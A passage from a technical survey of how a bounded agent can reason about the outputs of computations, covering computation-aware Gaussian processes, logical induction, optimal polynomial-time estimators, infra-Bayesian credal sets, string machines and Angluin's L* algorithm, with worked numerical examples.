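For example, suppose a quantity has prior variance 1, and two sensors each measure it with independent noise of variance 1. Someone who makes full use of both readings has a remaining variance of 1/3. If she has only had time to process the first reading, her variance is 1/2, of which 1/3 would remain however long she computed and 1/6 comes from the unfinished computation. If she had started with the sum of the two readings, she would have reached 1/3 in a single step, because the sum contains everything the readings reveal about the quantity.

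At each step of the full method, called IterGP, the algorithm chooses a combination of the measurements and computes a single number that measures how far the current weights are from fitting it. The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to update its distribution over the weights given that number. Wenger and colleagues chose the prior over the weights so that the predictions before the first step are the same as if there were no data, which makes sense because no measurements have been processed yet. After n independent steps, the weights are exact and only the uncertainty from limited data remains.

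At any stage in between,

combined variance = variance from limited data + variance from unfinished computation
= prior variance − reduction achieved so far.

The two terms in the first line each take too much computation to evaluate, because they involve the exact solution. The second line takes little, because it uses only quantities the algorithm has already computed. The algorithm can therefore calculate its total uncertainty exactly without determining how much of it more computing would remove.

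Different choices of combinations correspond to familiar approximations. Processing one measurement at a time gives a partial Cholesky decomposition, a standard way of solving linear equations. Choosing combinations according to the remaining misfit gives conjugate gradients. A third choice resembles *inducing point* methods, which summarize the data with a few representative points.

Wenger and colleagues compared two versions of IterGP with their ordinary counterparts on standard datasets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points and 9 to 26 input variables. They repeated each experiment ten times with new random splits of the data. They first compared one version with a conjugate gradient method from GPyTorch, a widely used software library. The two methods make identical predictions by construction, and their stated uncertainties were nearly equal in quality. IterGP needed half the computation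 because it reuses results from the prediction to compute the variance, while GPyTorch has to solve further equations.

The second comparison was with SVGP, a popular inducing point method that does not model computational uncertainty. Both methods used the same randomly placed points, with settings that Wenger and colleagues had tuned for SVGP. Once there were more than a few points, IterGP had lower prediction error and better uncertainty estimates on every dataset. However, with n measurements and i inducing points, IterGP takes on the order of n²i operations and SVGP ni², so with 50,000 measurements and 500 points IterGP does roughly 100 times as much work. The experiment therefore shows that IterGP can make better predictions from the same points by using more computation, but not that it would win with equal computing time.

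Later work extends the method and tries to reduce the computation it needs. *Affine Tracing* (2026) calls computation-aware Gaussian processes an emerging use of probabilistic linear solvers and cites new variants from 2024 and 2025. A 2024 paper by Wenger and others addresses linear-time inference and the choice of kernel settings. Pförtner, Wenger, Cockayne and Hennig developed a version for Kalman filters, the standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Latent Kronecker Structure* (2025) cites this version.

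Wenger and colleagues mention in a footnote that IterGP's predictions are the same as those of an exact Gaussian process that has seen only the processed combinations of the measurements. Its unfinished computation is therefore equivalent to unread data, so Bayes' rule handles it smoothly. This is an important limitation for an agent with a computer, because not all computational uncertainty is equivalent to unread data. Someone who does not know the ten-millionth digit of π, for example, has no unread measurements that would reveal it.

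### What the guarantees assume

The posterior standard deviation has a second meaning that does not involve probability. Cockayne and colleagues note that it equals the worst-case error over a certain space of functions. For the Brownian prior, this space contains functions that start at 0 and have a finite *norm*, which is the square root of the integral of the squared slope. The norm measures how much a function wiggles. For every function in the space,

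error of the estimate ≤ norm of the function × posterior standard deviation.

The norm of x² is 1.15, so the error of the estimate from five points is at most 0.083. The norm of x² + sin²(4πx) is 8.85, so the error could be as large as 0.64. The actual errors were 0.0104 and 0.49, both within the bound, although the standard deviation alone was misleading in both cases. From the five values, one can infer only that the norm is at least 1.146, so to use the bound, one needs to know from some other source how wiggly the function can be.

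The space also excludes typical draws from the prior. A path of Brownian motion is so jagged that its norm is infinite with probability 1. The same number therefore describes the average squared error for very rough functions and the worst error for much smoother ones.

Wenger and colleagues prove a similar bound for IterGP. At any new point, the prediction differs from the true function by at most the function's norm times the square root of the sum of the combined variance and the noise variance. Here too, the function must belong to the kernel's function space, and its norm is usually unknown. The bound is tight, since functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to it. They also prove a corresponding bound, using only the computational part of the variance, on how far the prediction is from what the full computation would have given.

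They also prove that the prediction reaches the exact one in at most n independent steps. How fast it gets there depends on the choice of steps, and an unlucky sequence can leave the weights at their starting values until the very last one. Conjugate gradients do much better. After i steps, the error in the weights is at most

2·((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ⁱ

times its initial size, where κ is the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix. If κ is 100, 27 steps guarantee an error below 1% of the initial one. If κ is 10,000, it takes 265. But an agent that is short of computing time can't readily use this formula, because finding κ may take more computation than it can afford.

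How quickly the error in a numerical integral shrinks depends on the smoothness of the integrand. For the trapezoidal rule with n evaluation points, Hennig and colleagues give an error proportional to 1/n on sufficiently regular functions, and 1/n² if the function is also differentiable. The error of Monte Carlo methods shrinks only as 1/√n, but they work on very rough functions. Cockayne and colleagues cite proofs that the whole probability distribution over the integral's value narrows around the true value as n grows, provided that the kernel and the integrand meet certain smoothness conditions.

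These results somewhat resemble regret bounds because they hold for every function in a class and are looser for more complicated functions. However, they bound the error of an estimate, not the reward an agent loses by acting on it, and they cover only functions with a known degree of smoothness.

### Are the priors just convenient?

Numerical analysts have long suspected that the probabilities in these methods reflect what is easy to calculate. They can often prove that an error stays within strict limits, whereas a normal distribution gives some probability to errors of any size. Cockayne and colleagues mention earlier critics who argued that numerical errors can be highly structured, so it is a mistake to model them as independent random disturbances. Oates and Sullivan add the practical complaint that a user could simply keep computing until a standard error check falls below her tolerance.

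Hennig and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian priors are convenient. Numerical methods typically replace a hard problem with a series of linear ones, and Gaussian beliefs remain Gaussian under linear operations. But they argue that a prior about a computation is easier to check than a prior about the physical world, because the computer has the source code. A program can determine from an integrand's code how many times the integrand is differentiable, and the user can then choose a prior to match. The formula x² + sin²(4πx) contains a wave that repeats every quarter of the interval, which is exactly the spacing of the five points, so someone who read the formula would choose different points.

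This is a good reply when the code is easy to analyze. But working out which prior a long program justifies is itself a computation, and the agent may not have time for it. Hennig and colleagues presented better methods of this kind as a future prospect, and acknowledged that formal analysis was at an early stage and efficient software was still being developed. *ProbNum* (2021) has since provided a shared Python library of probabilistic methods.

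Oates and Sullivan respond to the practical complaint by narrowing the claim. If finishing a computation takes less work than quantifying the error of a rough answer, it is better to finish. For x², evaluating a thousand more points takes almost no work, so computing a distribution over the answer is a waste of effort. Probabilistic methods are worthwhile when finishing takes a lot of computation, as in a large simulation, or when there is an interesting trade-off between accuracy and computation.

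The priors in numerical methods work because nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs, so one evaluation gives information about many others. But for an arbitrary program, changing one digit of the input can change the output completely, so an agent needs some other structure to learn from.

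## Logical induction and other standards for bounded belief

Logical induction learns from any pattern in mathematics that a fast program could bet on. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language such as that of arithmetic, including sentences about what particular programs output. The reasoner treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If it assigns a probability of 0.1, it will buy or sell shares at ten cents.

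Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Hacking's theory leaves open which probabilities a person should hold before she finds a proof. They propose that no efficient bettor should be able to exploit her probabilities if she uses them as prices for bets.

### The market

The reasoner posts new prices every day, while a *deductive process* reveals a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

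A *trader* is a program that decides each day, based on the prices, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³. A trader does not have to estimate whether a sentence is true. For example, it can compare the prices of a sentence and its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

Many shares may never pay out, because some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion*,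 and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

Suppose that arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices never changed, the trader could keep repeating this and gain without limit.

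The criterion still allows some losses to better-informed bettors. A trader with the ten-millionth digit of π written into its code can buy the right ticket for ten cents, but its gains end once the deductive process reveals the digit and the price rises to a dollar.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into a single trader, which they call a trading firm, then chooses prices at which the firm cannot make money.

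The algorithm lists the efficient traders and brings in one more each day. It runs a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget. It combines the copies into a single trader, the firm, in which the copy of trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm would get a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the rest, so it would exploit the market too.

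The algorithm then sets the day's prices based on how the firm would trade at any given prices. For a single sentence, it could raise the price while the firm would buy and lower it while the firm would sell, until the firm either does not trade, buys at a full dollar, or sells at zero. The firm cannot profit in any of these cases. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to them that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain therefore stays below one dollar, so neither it nor any single trader exploits the market.

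For example, suppose the firm contains only two traders. One has weight 1/4 and buys 0.1 − p shares at price p, and the other has weight 1/8 and buys 0.5 − p shares (a negative number means selling). Their weighted trades cancel at p ≈ 0.23. If the second trader keeps losing money, its budget forces it to trade less, and the price moves toward 0.1.

The proof requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price on a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below fifty cents" by buying when the price is below fifty cents and selling when it is not. With continuous traders, the price of such a sentence approaches fifty cents, and no efficient trader can predict which side of fifty cents it will be on.

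### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with limited deductive ability. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved ten others follow. For example, every price eventually settles, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. This rules out the endless swings Demski and Garrabrant warn about.

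Logical inductors can also learn patterns in the outputs of programs that take too long to run. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this and its running time grows very quickly with its input n. For any n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. A logical inductor's price for the nth such sentence on day n approaches one dollar, even if the deductive process does not confirm the sentence until day 2ⁿ. If the price were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least five cents and repeat.

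The same theorem applies to Kosoy's example of a slow program P1 and a fast program P2 that may be equivalent to it. If the two programs always agree, a logical inductor eventually learns to expect, by day n, that they agree on input n, however long P1 would take to confirm it. This gives a reasoner some basis for trusting P2 where it cannot run P1, which Kosoy's example did not provide. The theorem gives no bound on how large n must be before the trust begins.

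Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that a trader can use. Let A(n) be a function that grows so fast that nobody can compute the A(n)th digit of π by day n. Suppose also that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a subsequence of these digits in which 7 is more or less common than usual. Then a good reasoner's price on day n for "the A(n)th digit of π is a 7" must approach ten cents. If it stayed at seven cents, a trader could pay $70 for a thousand shares over time and collect about $100. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable, but the assumption is reasonable.

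Logical inductors are also calibrated in that, of the sentences they give a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that this percentage converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where it does not. They group sentences into blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and one hard-to-compute digit determines whether all the sentences in a block are true or all are false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, a logical inductor that assigns it looks badly calibrated.

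### The reasoner does not choose what to compute

The deductive process proves theorems on a fixed schedule that the reasoner can't change, whereas an agent with a computer can run whichever program it needs next.

Suppose the agent at the gambling machine wants to know what P1 outputs for today's number. If P1 runs for ten minutes at a billion steps per second, it takes 600 billion steps. If the shortest proof of the result writes out every step, it has at least 600 billion characters, so the standard deductive process would not reveal the result until day 600 billion at the earliest. An agent with a computer could run P1 and get the result in ten minutes. A designer could choose a deductive process that gets to P1 sooner, but would have to know in advance that P1 matters. Garrabrant and colleagues list among their algorithm's main drawbacks that it has no way of selecting which questions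 to work on.

### Kosoy's complaints

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says logical induction may be useful in a metacognitive agent, but gives four reasons it is not enough.

Her first complaint is that logical induction guarantees good beliefs, while she wants a guarantee about the reward an agent earns in the outside world. In a discussion with Demski, she asked why an agent should care whether traders could exploit it if nobody in its environment can make those trades. Demski agreed that this is a weakness and said he would like a formal connection to more practical criteria. But he thought that reasoning about exploitation deserved some credit because it implies so many properties that are appealing for other reasons.

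She also objects that the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful rates of convergence. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount in a finite time. Kosoy considers learning from a fixed sequence of theorems "bound to be astronomically inefficient", and wants the agent to choose which programs to run so that it needs few samples. Garrabrant and colleagues do not dispute the slow convergence, and say that the bounds on it are uncomputable.

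The third complaint is that the theory does not require the algorithm to be feasible to run. The algorithm finds prices by brute force, and checking even one set of prices for 100 unrelated sentences may require considering 2^100 (about 10^30) truth assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues note that allowing only faster traders, such as those that take at most on the order of n² steps, would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster. That reasoner would still need a method for finding its prices.

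Finally, logical induction does not use what it learns to improve its own procedure. Traders with bad strategies run through their budgets and lose influence, so the prices improve, but the procedure that lists traders and searches for prices stays the same. If the reasoner came to believe that some shortcut finds equally good prices in a fraction of the time, it would not switch to it, whereas Kosoy hopes that a metacognitive agent would.

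### Demski's defense

Demski values logical induction mainly because it helped him understand what it means to estimate the truth of a mathematical claim well. The criterion does not prescribe how a reasoner works internally, so it applies to many possible reasoners. To argue that rational beliefs must have some property, one only has to describe a trader that would profit if those beliefs lacked it.

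Garrabrant and colleagues defend their algorithm similarly, by comparing it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Nobody can run that predictor either, but its basic idea of consulting many predictors and favoring those that are simple and accurate is now common in machine learning. This is a good answer to the complaint about feasibility but a weaker one to the complaint about rates, because we can infer little about an agent with one minute per decision from a standard that permits a million days of nonsense.

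Demski also thinks the theory captures a kind of rational change of mind that Bayesian theory leaves out. Someone may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view, without any new evidence she could name. Kosoy replied that an agent with a computer does something similar. Its beliefs about the outside world seem to change for no reason to an observer who sees only its interactions with that world, but the agent is updating on the outputs of programs. Demski accepted this, but still wanted a general standard that doesn't depend on knowing where the hidden evidence comes from.

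Kosoy was also fairly sure that her agent could imitate the reasoners Demski had in mind by running such a reasoner as a program and learning how far to trust it. She added that an agent whose hypotheses were all opaque programs of this kind would need too much data and computing time, so some hypotheses should have a structure the agent can use directly.

A further disagreement concerns infra-Bayesian agents, which represent their uncertainty with credal sets and plan for the worst case. Demski pointed out that they do not "respect logic", by which he means giving probability 1 to tautologies, or probability 0 to contradictions, at least when a proof of reasonable length exists. Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly as a result. Demski did not have one and did not claim that such agents are defective. He found it plausible that they would handle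 the difficult cases well by discarding hypotheses that perform badly. He objected that such a theory explains less, because logical reasoning is an important part of rationality and the theory doesn't show how it works. This objection is not a reason to prefer logical induction if the aim is to guarantee reward.

The two approaches may be compatible. In a later comment on her *Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reported that new work on infra-Bayesian regret bounds has important connections to a version of logical induction.

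### The best estimate within a time limit

Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a standard without a market in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). They consider questions drawn at random from a known distribution, with a parameter k for their size. An estimator gives a number for each question, and its error is the squared difference between that number and the correct answer, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no question. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time algorithm has a lower average error, except by an amount that vanishes as k grows.

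For example, suppose someone multiplies two random k-digit primes and asks whether the smaller one ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, and knowing the last digit of the product does not change these odds. An estimate of q therefore has an average squared error of 0.25(1 − q)² + 0.75q². The minimum is 0.1875, at q = 0.25, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of either 0 or one half. If no fast algorithm can learn anything about the answer from the product, then always answering 0.25 is optimal. If someone finds a fast way to factor numbers, 0.25 is no longer optimal, because a fast algorithm could then give the right answer.

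An efficient bettor also cannot profit on average by betting against an optimal estimator. Suppose a fast test assigns each question a number between −1 and 1, and the average product of that number and the amount by which the estimate is too low is c. Adding c times the test's number to each estimate would reduce the average squared error by at least c². Since an optimal estimator leaves no room for such an improvement, c must approach zero. Kosoy and Appel used results of this kind to show that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities and expected values. For instance, the estimate for a sum is approximately the sum of the estimates.

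They also proved that optimal estimators exist in two broad settings. In one, the estimator receives a short string of helpful information for each problem size, which may be very hard to find. In the other, one can efficiently generate random questions together with their answers, for example by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and asking for the factors of the product. The estimator can then test many short programs on solved examples and use the one with the lowest error, much as Kosoy's agent tests candidates for P2 against P1.

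This takes polynomial time but is still impractical. If the estimator tries every program of up to log₂ k bits, it has about 2k programs to test. At k = 1,000,000, the longest programs it tries are only about 20 bits. To include programs of 100 bits, k would have to be 2^100.

The estimator may do any calculations within its time limit, but the theory scores only the final estimate. It therefore gives no guidance on which calculations are worth doing, and it counts errors on unimportant questions as heavily as errors on important ones. Kosoy's criticisms of logical induction, that it concerns belief rather than reward and that its guarantees are asymptotic, also apply to this earlier work of hers.

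### Judging choices by reward

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer made reward part of the standard in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each decision and predicts the reward.

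The agent has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may disregard it only if the rewards fall short of its predictions.

Suppose every decision is a choice between a certain reward of 0.15 and a ticket that pays 1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 0.5. Over 100 tests it predicts a total reward of 50 but earns about 10, so the agent can disregard it. Another hypothesis recommends the certain reward and predicts 0.15, which is always correct. The agent can never reject this hypothesis, so its estimate must eventually stay at 0.15 or above. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn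 at least 0.15 per decision. The same argument works for any option whose reward an efficient program can predict. Oesterheld and his coauthors also prove that the agent learns to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward, which for this ticket is 0.1.

They construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts. The agent follows the highest bidder that can afford its bid, deducts the bid from that account and adds the actual reward. With $10 in its account, the hypothesis that recommends the ticket loses about 40 cents per test, so it runs out of money after about 25 tests. The agent also pays every hypothesis a small allowance so that it can test each one again from time to time, but the total allowance per decision shrinks toward zero. The agent only has to find the highest bid, so it doesn't have to search for prices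 as logical induction does. Its running time only needs to be slightly longer than that of the hypotheses it considers.

This standard answers Kosoy's complaint about reward and largely answers the one about computing time. It is still asymptotic, and the auction may take a very long time to reach a useful hypothesis. It also requires the agent to keep experimenting, which is dangerous if a single bad choice can be a trap. It is weaker than a regret bound because it compares the agent's rewards with what hypotheses predict, rather than with what the best policy would have earned. Oesterheld and his coauthors chose this comparison because they wanted a theory that also covers games in which other players predict the agent, where it can be unclear what a different choice would have earned.

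The agent still has no good way to choose what to compute. Each hypothesis does its own calculations within a fixed time limit, and the theory imposes no penalty for them. A designer could include "run this program" among the options, but running a program earns no reward by itself. Its benefit comes in later decisions, and the agent tests each prediction only against the immediate reward.

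## Representing and learning how programs behave

To learn from the outputs of programs, an agent needs a set of possible outputs to spread its beliefs over. It also needs hypotheses that connect programs to each other. Without them, it would learn about only one program from each run and nothing about programs it can't run in time. Kosoy has proposed a way to represent such hypotheses, and thinks the agent could learn them with methods computer scientists developed in the 1980s for identifying an unknown machine.

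### Counterpossibles

Three programs, A, B and C, each output 0 or 1. A computes the ten-millionth digit of π and outputs 1 if the digit is odd. B runs A and outputs the opposite. C computes the same output as A using a different formula for π. The three outputs can combine in eight ways, and only one of these combinations is correct.

A *counterpossible* is an assignment of outputs to programs that the agent cannot yet rule out, though at most one such assignment is true. Kosoy writes Γ for the set of all counterpossibles. If the agent starts with no knowledge of the three programs, Γ has eight members. If its designer builds in the rule that B is the opposite of A, four remain:

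| A | B | C | Do A and C agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A and C can't disagree, since both formulas are correct. But the agent doesn't know this without a proof or a lot of testing, so all four assignments stay in Γ. If it runs A and gets 1, the two assignments that give A a 0 are removed from Γ.

In a real agent, Γ would cover every program in some programming language, and the outputs could contain more than a single bit. One example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. In that example, the agent has beliefs about which pairs of expressions reduce to the same result.

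The rules that a designer builds into Γ have to be weak. The strongest possible rule would admit only the true assignment, which would make the agent logically omniscient, and no algorithm could apply it. Even modest rules can require too much computation. If every assignment in Γ had to treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly, the agent would have to solve the satisfiability problem to find out whether a long program made of these operations could output 1, and that problem has no known fast general solution. Kosoy therefore asks only for "weak consistency", meaning conditions that still allow the agent to learn in a feasible amount of time. The designer may even impose no conditions at all. The agent has to learn from its runs whatever the designer left out.

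A hypothesis's predictions about the outside world can depend on the counterpossible. For instance, the hypothesis that P1 outputs the paying lever predicts "left" in every counterpossible where P1 outputs "left" for today's number, and "right" in every one where it outputs "right".

### Why no hypothesis is complete

No ordinary probability distribution on Γ that an agent can compute gives positive probability to the truth about all programs.

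Suppose the agent has a procedure that always finishes and returns the probability that a given program outputs 1. Someone who knows the procedure can write a program D1 that applies it to D1's own code and outputs whichever bit the procedure gives the lower probability, so the agent gives D1's actual output a probability of at most one half. A program D2 can do the same with the agent's probability for D2 given the output of D1, and each later program can do the same given the outputs of all the earlier ones. The agent's joint probability for the actual outputs of the first 100 such programs is at most 2^(−100), or about one in 10^30. If the agent gave weight w to a hypothesis that predicts every output correctly, this joint probability could never fall below w. But it eventually falls below every positive number as more programs are added, so w must be zero.

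These programs are contrived, and an agent might never need to know what they output. Even so, the learning problem is nonrealizable however much computing power the agent has, as long as its beliefs are computable. But Kosoy points out that if the outside world is computable, a short hypothesis of the form "the world behaves like program P" describes it exactly, and the agent is uncertain only about what P outputs. In that case, an agent with a computer can move all of its nonrealizability into its beliefs about programs, though it still has to deal with it there.

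In AXRP (2021), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy connects nonrealizability with an agent being part of the physical world it reasons about. She developed infra-Bayesianism, her theory of agents that plan for the worst case, partly to deal with nonrealizability.

### Credal sets and Murphy

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to be true without being complete. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a forecaster who suspects that the data obey some regularities but has no theory of everything else. For instance, every second bit of a sequence might be 0 while the other bits follow no pattern that the forecaster could compute. Kosoy represents such a partial theory as a convex set of probability distributions, and describes the problem as intermediate between the realizable case and the case where anything may happen. For any countable list of partial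 theories, she gives a forecasting method whose forecasts come to agree with each theory that the data satisfy.

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For the three programs, the hypothesis that A and C always agree eliminates the two counterpossibles in which they disagree, but provides no information about which of the other two is true. Its credal set therefore contains every distribution that gives probability q to the outputs 1, 0, 1 and probability 1 − q to the outputs 0, 1, 0, where q is between 0 and 1 inclusive.

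An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each policy by its worst expected reward over the credal set. In AXRP's *14* (2022), another interview, Kosoy explains this through an imagined adversary, usually called Murphy after the law that anything that can go wrong will. The agent chooses a policy, and then Murphy chooses the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy.

Suppose someone offers the agent three bets:

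- A ticket that pays a dollar if A outputs 1 has a price of 50 cents. Murphy sets q to 0, so the agent expects to lose 50 cents and declines.
- A ticket that pays a dollar if A and C agree has a price of 90 cents. Murphy has no distribution in which they disagree, so the agent buys it and gains ten cents.
- A pair of tickets, one on A outputting 1 and one on B outputting 1, has a price of 90 cents. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gains ten cents again.

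The agent thus profits from the regularity without needing to guess q. It can also pay to run a program. If running A costs 5 cents and a ticket on either A or B costs 50 cents, the agent can run A, buy the winning ticket and gain 45 cents whatever Murphy chooses.

The hypothesis limits how pessimistic worst-case planning is. Murphy can choose only among the distributions it allows, so a more specific hypothesis guarantees more reward. The hypothesis that allows every distribution is certainly true, but it usually guarantees very little. The agent therefore has to learn hypotheses that are true but specific enough to be useful. If the actual outputs are better for the agent than the ones Murphy would have chosen, it earns more than its guarantee.

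It is less clear what it means for such a hypothesis to be true, because program outputs are fixed rather than drawn from a distribution. Kosoy suggests counting a credal set as true if the actual outputs look like a random sample from one of its distributions. She would make "look like" precise with a computationally bounded version of Martin-Löf randomness, a standard definition under which a sequence is random if it passes every computable statistical test. Then "each remote digit of π is a 7 with probability one tenth" would be true if no fast test could tell the digits from random ones.

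Kosoy also conjectures that an agent would never run out of regularities to discover. More precisely, every true hypothesis has a more specific true version that the agent could not reach by adding any finite number of observations to the original. This condition rules out memorization, since an agent can make any incomplete hypothesis more specific by adding the output of one more program. Requiring infinitely many new predictions would not rule it out, because one memorized fact can yield infinitely many predictions. For example, an agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 can predict the output of every program that begins "if 2 + 2 = 4 then output 0". Kosoy thinks the conjecture is very probably true, but has no proof.

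### Tree automata

A credal set over all programs is an infinite object, so the agent needs a compact way to describe it. Kosoy starts from finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Hypotheses based on them often allow efficient learning. An ordinary automaton reads a sequence of symbols in order, which suits a history of events. But programs are more naturally represented as trees, in which each operation branches into the parts it combines.

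A *tree automaton* reads such a tree from the bottom up. It assigns a state to each of the smallest parts, then uses a table to look up the state of each larger part from its operation and the states of the parts inside it. The state of the whole program is the automaton's prediction.

For example, two states, "odd" and "even", are enough for an automaton to predict whether an arithmetic expression made of 1, + and × has an odd result. The number 1 is odd, a sum is odd if exactly one of its parts is, and a product is odd if both of its parts are. In (1 + 1 + 1) × (1 + 1), the left side gets "odd" and the right side gets "even", so the whole expression, which equals 6, gets "even". A product of a million threes has 477,122 digits, but the automaton finds that it is odd without computing any of them. This is an incomplete hypothesis about programs, because it specifies only whether each result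 is odd and leaves the rest to Murphy.

The entries in the table can also be probabilities or credal sets, so that an automaton can represent uncertainty. However, it can then give wrong probabilities for programs that repeat a subroutine. Suppose an automaton gives a slow subroutine Q an even chance of outputting 0 or 1, and a program runs Q twice and outputs 1 if the results are equal. The program's tree contains two copies of Q, and the automaton chooses a state for each independently. It therefore assigns a probability of one half to the two results being equal, although they are certain to be.

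Tree automata can also become enormous. Suppose a hypothesis depends on whether a string of 0s and 1s repeats every 20 symbols. A single automaton that checks this has to store the first 20 symbols, which takes about two million states. The same check can be described more simply with 20 small automata. The first checks that symbols 1, 21, 41 and so on are all equal, the second does the same for symbols 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the rest cover the remaining positions. Each needs at most 61 states, so together they need at most 1,220. The single automaton's table is over a thousand times longer than the small automata's tables combined, and for a period of 40 it would be hundreds of millions of times longer.

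### String machines

To address both problems, Kosoy proposes a language for assembling automata from parts, which she calls *string machines*. The name comes from string diagrams, a notation in which boxes connected by wires represent processes that pass results to one another. Each box is a *transducer*, an automaton that produces output as it reads its input. A string machine's description grows with the number of boxes and the size of each one, rather than with the number of combined states. The test for a repeating string needs only 20 small boxes in a row.

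A program that repeats a subroutine Q can define it once and refer to it twice, so that the program forms a network rather than a tree. The probabilistic version of string machines also draws its random choices from a shared record. When the machine reaches the second copy of Q, it reuses the choices it made for the first, so both copies give the same result.

String machines can also build and run other string machines. For example, a string machine can test whether a word is a palindrome, which no ordinary finite automaton can do because the task requires unlimited memory. The string machine reads the word and builds a chain of checkers, one for each letter, adding each new checker to the front. Each checker removes the first letter of its input if it matches the checker's own letter, and otherwise reports a failure. The machine then sends the original word through the chain. For "stop",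 the first checker tests for "p", but the first letter is "s", so the word fails. For "level", every checker succeeds and no letters remain, so the word passes.

If a machine could run other machines without limit, it could imitate any Turing machine, and the agent would again have hypotheses that may never finish running. Kosoy therefore gives each machine a level and allows it to run only machines of lower levels.

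*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Cataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) studies how long such machines take to run. It assigns a size to all data on the wires and considers machines whose boxes have finitely many states and make no random choices. Under some technical conditions, the size of each box's output is at most a fixed multiple of the size of its inputs, plus a constant. For any one machine that does not build others, the total amount of data its boxes read therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the input.

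The amount of data can still grow exponentially as more boxes are added to a chain. If each of 30 boxes doubles the length of its input, the last one produces about a billion times as much data as the first one received. Cataltepe and Kosoy gave conditions that prevent this. Each box may multiply its data by at most a fixed factor, the amounts it adds may grow only polynomially with the length of the chain, and the number of boxes that multiply their data may grow only logarithmically with that length. For example, if ten boxes in a chain of 1,000 double their data and the rest leave its length unchanged, the data grows by a factor of 1,024. These conditions also help determine when a machine that builds a long chain and then runs it will finish in polynomial time.

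### Learning an automaton by asking questions

The agent still has to find the right automaton. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presents an algorithm, L*, with which a learner can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of question. The learner can choose an input and ask for the output, which amounts to running the automaton. It can also propose a complete automaton, and either learn that the proposal is correct or receive a counterexample, an input on which the proposal is wrong.

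L* relies on the fact that two inputs lead to the same state if no continuation distinguishes them. It keeps a table with rows for inputs and columns for continuations, where each entry is the output when the input is followed by the continuation. Inputs with different rows must lead to different states.

Suppose the agent studies programs that apply "not" and "identity" to the value "true" any number of times, as in not(identity(true)). It doesn't know what the two operations do. At first the only column is the empty continuation, so each row has a single entry. The agent runs "true" and the two programs that add one operation to it, then extends the table as needed:

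| Step | Program | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true |
| 1 | not(true) | false |
| 1 | identity(true) | true |
| 2 | not(not(true)) | true |
| 2 | identity(not(true)) | false |

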